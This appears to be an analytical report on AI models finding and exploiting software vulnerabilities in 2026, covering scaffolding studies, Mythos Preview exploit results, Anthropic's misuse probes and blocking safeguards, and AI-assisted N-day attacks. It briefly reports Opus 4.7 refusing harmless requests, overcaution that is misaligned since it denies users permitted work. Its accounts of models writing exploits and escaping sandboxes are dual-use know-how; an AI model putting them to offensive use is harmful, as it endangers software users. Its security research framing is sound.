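Whenever the model labels code as safe, Code-Augur makes it add a check to the program for the assumption behind that label. A fuzzer then tries to make the check fail. Little CMS, a colour-conversion library, shows how this can help. It keeps two descriptions of an image, which should agree on the number of values per pixel. A function appears to compare them, so a model reading the code may conclude that it is safe. But the function accepts one special type of image without comparing anything. An attacker's file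 can therefore specify 13 values per pixel in one description and one in the other, which later makes the program read past the end of a four-byte buffer. An ordinary fuzzer doesn't detect the mismatch itself, because nothing crashes when it first appears. If the program checks that the two numbers match, the fuzzer can search for a file that makes the check fail.

When Code-Augur ran with Sonnet, 54 of its 117 findings came from the model reading code, 45 from failed checks and 18 from ordinary fuzzing. Nine of those 18 were in the recently disclosed set, although OSS-Fuzz already tests those projects continuously. A new fuzzing run might therefore have found some of Anthropic's 500 bugs too, though probably a minority.

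Code-Augur, the elaborate scaffold, outperformed Claude Code only on bugs outside the two lists. It found 41 of the 63 listed bugs, while Claude Code with Sonnet found 42. It also found 76 unlisted bugs, twice as many as Claude Code. Luo and colleagues were testing their own system, and they appear to have run each target only once with Sonnet. Even so, the result gives good reason to think that Anthropic's simple set-up missed bugs that the same model could have found.

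Galea Curmi and Wilde got a result more favourable to Carlini. They tested several prompts on one web program written in TypeScript, a language in which memory corruption is rarely a concern. They gave four models either a minimal prompt, a detailed one with advice on types of bugs and false alarms, or the detailed one plus a map of how the program's functions connect. These are the average numbers of confirmed security bugs over two runs:

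| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt more than doubled GLM-5.1's total but added only 8% to GPT-5.5's. The map helped only the smallest model, and the others did worse with it than with the detailed prompt alone. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, therefore gained little from extra guidance, as Carlini would expect. All the tests used the same scanner to choose files and the same later checks, so even the tests with the minimal prompt included a fair amount of scaffolding.

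Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran three versions of Claude with the detailed prompt. On average, Opus 4.6 found 65 confirmed security bugs, the newer Opus 4.8 found 49.5, and Opus 5 found 76.5. Opus 4.8 made fewer false reports than Opus 4.6 (12% against 20%), so it may just have been more cautious. A newer model doesn't always find more bugs with an old prompt. The security company XBOW also found that it had to change how it prompted Opus 4.7 to benefit from the upgrade.

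Using several models also helped. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 distinct security bugs across 24 pairings of model and agent software, and the best pairing found only 160 of them in two runs. Anthropic used only its own models, so it missed any bugs that only another company's model would have found.

### Does the simple method work with other models?

The method also works with at least some other models. Wang and colleagues had already succeeded with GPT-5 and a similar method. In the Code-Augur study, DeepSeek V4 Pro running inside Claude Code found about 18 bugs beyond the listed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, rates DeepSeek V4 Pro as comparable on cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, the model with which Carlini saw the big jump. These results suggest that the method needs a model above some level of ability, but not Claude in particular.

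In April 2026, Stanislav Fort of the bug-hunting company Aisle ran a more widely quoted test on much smaller, cheap models. He showed them the relevant code for bugs that Anthropic had publicised for Mythos Preview. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised an overflow in FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one of the eight recovered the whole chain of errors in a subtler OpenBSD bug, and another classed the code as robust. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model.

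Fort's test left out the hardest part of the job, which is searching a whole project for the bug. He had already isolated the faulty function and explained where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

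Fort later gave six of the models the fixed version of the FreeBSD function, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 attempts. At that rate, a model checking 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a bug, might catch all ten but would also produce about 6,660 false reports. The real rate would probably be lower, since a recently fixed function looks more suspicious than most. Fort acknowledged the problem and argued that it shows why the surrounding system is essential. An ASan check could reject the false reports, but the model would first have to write an input for each one, which Fort's test didn't require.

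Aisle's bug reports are better evidence for Fort's view. By April, the company had more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including all 12 in one OpenSSL release. Fort later put the total above 200 in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Aisle had used models from several companies, and he wrote that its best results came from models other than Anthropic's. But Aisle sells the system it used, and its totals don't show how many of the bugs the same models would have found with a ten-line script.

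### How far "out of the box" holds up

"Out of the box" is a fair description of the search if the phrase covers using OSS-Fuzz entry points and repeated runs. Other researchers have since found bugs with much the same setup, so the 500 bugs Anthropic found didn't depend on an undisclosed tool.

The claim that better models made this possible is probably also right. In the three tests on OSS-Fuzz projects, the newer model found two or three times as much, and Carlini's experience with Linux suggests a larger gap. Newer models don't always do better, though, since Opus 4.8 found fewer bugs than Opus 4.6 in Galea Curmi and Wilde's web program. Anthropic hasn't compared older and newer models on the 500, and its success doesn't show that scaffolding matters little, because Luo and colleagues found many more bugs by building more scaffolding around the same model.

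Anthropic could still run the most useful of the missing experiments. It could take a few hundred of the original entry points, restore the code as it was that winter, and run each model (Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) 20 times on every entry point. All three models were released by the day of the announcement, so they are unlikely to have learned about the bugs from the published fixes.

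## Did the low need for guidance help attackers as well as defenders?

The low need for guidance could help attackers too, at least in finding bugs. Anyone who paid for Claude could have run much the same search as Anthropic without building special tools. A host of Security Cryptography Whatever asked Carlini whether an ordinary subscriber could repeat his work. Carlini said that customers had access to the "exact set of weights" he was using (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The main difference he mentioned was how much money he had spent.

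Carlini called the low effort "both good and bad", because the work that the search used to take had kept most people out.

An attacker can also skip much of what Anthropic's team did, such as writing patches and dealing with maintainers. One good bug may be enough if the victim runs the affected software. But an attacker usually has to turn the bug into an exploit, a working attack that achieves more than a crash. Much of the argument about who benefits depends on how hard that step is.

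Carlini also worried about attackers who don't look for new bugs. He said most attacks succeed because someone forgot to update a service or set it up badly. Models could let people with little skill find and attack many such services. He couldn't scan strangers' computers to measure this risk, but he feared a return to the early 2000s, when self-spreading programs repeatedly disrupted the internet.

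### The case for going first

In February, Carlini and colleagues argued that defenders should "secure as much code as possible while the window exists". On the podcast, Carlini compared the models' new ability with Spectre, a weakness in computer processors. He said everyone was happier before they knew about Spectre, but the weakness already existed. He thought the best he could do was to measure the models' abilities and warn people loudly.

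The announcement itself probably told attackers little about how to search, since Wang and colleagues had already published a similar method.

Searching first gives defenders an advantage, because attackers who run the same model will tend to find the same bugs. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a given bug, 20 runs will find about 88% of such bugs. Once maintainers fixed those, an attacker with the same model would have only 12% left to find. The advantage is much smaller for harder bugs. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a given bug, about 82% would remain after 20 runs.

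Finding bugs helps defenders only if the fixes reach users, and maintainers were already falling behind on the reports. A better model may also find bugs that the previous one never would, and Carlini expected this to continue for a while. When a host asked whether he felt very confident about the security of Ghost, a publishing system he had searched for bugs, he said no.

### Safeguards on Claude, and their limits

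Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with a new way of detecting misuse, using new probes made specifically for cybersecurity. As a model writes a response, it calculates internal numbers called activations. A probe checks these for signs of a particular kind of harm, which lets Anthropic monitor far more use of Claude than people could read.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic may go beyond detecting misuse and "institute real-time intervention", including blocking traffic that it judged malicious. They admitted that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", and said they wanted to work with security researchers to reduce it. They didn't publish how much misuse the probes caught or how often the probes flagged legitimate work.

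Some friction for defenders is hard to avoid, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers and are probably far more numerous. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 security sessions are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 95 malicious sessions and 1,998 honest ones. Even a fairly accurate detector could therefore annoy a lot of researchers.

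Automatic blocking came in April with Opus 4.7. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic wanted to test the new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing stronger models widely. It had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. Users soon complained that Claude was refusing harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

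According to Security Boulevard (2026), Opus 4.7 solved 73.1% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, slightly less than the 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the Opus 4.6 score up from 66.6% after changing its test settings.

By October, Anthropic was treating bug-finding differently from more dangerous work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that anyone may use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that its safeguards may interrupt work such as checking whether an exploit works. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions at one of three levels. Individuals who prove their identity can get the lowest, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the other two, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest with the US government. Anthropic warns approved users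 that it may still block work they have permission to do.

The main objection is that none of this restrains people who use other models. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* called preventing misuse "probably impossible", because there are plenty of other providers and anyone can download an open model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 66.3% on CyberGym, about seven points below Opus 4.6's revised score. Anthropic also cannot monitor or block a model that somebody runs on their own computer.

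The objection is largely right about Opus 4.6, which was only moderately ahead of GPT-5.4. Safeguards are more useful on a model that is well ahead of the others, because attackers then have to wait for a comparable model.

### Two working exploits in several hundred attempts

In March, Anthropic had some evidence that defenders were ahead. After the search of Firefox, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude the vulnerabilities they had reported to Mozilla and asked it to write an exploit for each. To succeed, Claude had to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. They ran the test several hundred times, spending about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in only two cases.

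Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over one part of the browser. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the full browser would have stopped these attacks. An attacker would have needed another vulnerability to escape the sandbox.

Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. "This gives defenders the advantage," it wrote, though it doubted the gap would last very long.

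A low success rate doesn't do much to stop an attacker who can test exploits automatically and ignore the failures, just as Anthropic's team ignored the runs that found no bug. Carlini recalled about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of 0.4% and a cost of about $8 an attempt. Each success cost $2,000, which isn't much for an attack on a browser, even an incomplete one. The missing sandbox is the better reason to think that defenders were ahead.

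Firefox is also an unusually hard target. Opus 4.6 had already written a complete working attack for the Ghost bug, which didn't involve corrupting memory or escaping a sandbox. The defenders' advantage in March was therefore clearest for well-protected software such as browsers and much weaker for ordinary web applications.

### Mythos Preview, one month later

Anthropic published the Firefox result on 6 March. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in the same test. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of values inside the processor but did not produce a working exploit.

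The test still had no sandbox, and the 181 successes include repeated attempts at the same bugs. Carlini and colleagues didn't give the total number of attempts. If there were again about 500, the success rate rose from 0.4% to about 36%.

Outside this test, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in one browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox. With no human help after the initial request, it also found the FreeBSD bug and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same bug, but only with human guidance.

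The need for expertise was falling as well. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Little guidance had been enough to find bugs in February, and for people with access to Mythos Preview it was now sometimes enough to exploit them too.

Strong defences still helped. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them remotely because Linux has several layers of protection. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on the machine take it over.

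Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and hadn't said how often the model flagged correct code as vulnerable. That is a serious gap in the evidence about finding bugs, but it matters less for the Firefox comparison because the test shows whether an exploit works.

Anthropic gave the model to a limited group, which Security Boulevard put at roughly 50 partners, so that they could start fixing important software before others had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might benefit more in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly, but expected defenders to benefit more in the long term. They pointed out that people once worried that fuzzers would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now an essential defensive tool.

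Defenders can also check new code before anyone uses it, which attackers can't easily do. Carlini said on the podcast that he wouldn't be surprised if a model reviewing each change caught half the bugs developers would otherwise add by accident. Reviewing changes doesn't help with old bugs, or with devices that nobody updates.

Anthropic said that it hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. It said the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. If so, it may be hard to build a model that is excellent at fixing bugs but poor at exploiting them.

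The restriction on access was temporary. By October, individual security researchers could apply to use a later Mythos model. Publicly available models were improving too. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 was generally more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos 5.

### Patches can help attackers

Fixing a bug also creates a risk, because attackers can use the public patch to find the bug before everyone has updated. Security researchers call a bug at this stage an N-day.

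*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much models speed this up. The researchers gave Anthropic's models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and asked them to trigger each bug and then exploit it. Each model had three attempts at each task. Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

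| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox bugs triggered, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox bugs exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows bugs triggered, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows bugs exploited | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8, a public model, was fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering the bugs but far behind at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 exploited one of the Firefox bugs. So the gap Anthropic described in March, between finding bugs and exploiting them, still existed in the models customers could buy but was much smaller in Anthropic's best model.

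Mythos Preview produced the first of its eight Firefox exploits in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. These patches reached users in a release a median of 19 days after they appeared in Firefox's public code. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited at least one.

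These are demanding tests, but they don't cover a whole attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows ones started from an account with limited access to the computer. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues argued that writing the exploit used to be the main obstacle, because few people had the skills. They cited a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such bugs took attackers a month or more to exploit.

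This complicates Anthropic's plan to find and fix bugs before attackers find them. When an open-source project fixes a bug Claude found, the change is usually public straight away, but users may have to wait for a release, as they did with GhostScript and OpenSC. The bug is still worth fixing, since an attacker might find it anyway, but the fix may put users in more danger until they update.

### Attacks in the second half of 2026

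Attackers didn't need Claude to take advantage of this delay. On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that the agents wrote exploits for two bugs disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 affected organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

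The attacker used a cheap model that anyone can download, so Anthropic's safeguards couldn't have stopped the attack. This strongly supports the objection that critics raised in February. But the bugs were already public, so the campaign doesn't show that attackers were using such models to find new bugs. The campaign is closer to Carlini's other worry, about people who haven't installed an update.

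Sometimes an attacker may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before a public fix existed, after he told them roughly what it was about. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, because a leaked hint may be enough for an attacker.

In October, news of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. The timing alone doesn't prove that the attackers used AI. There is more direct evidence that attackers want tools for this work. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November, Google found an AI system designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits.
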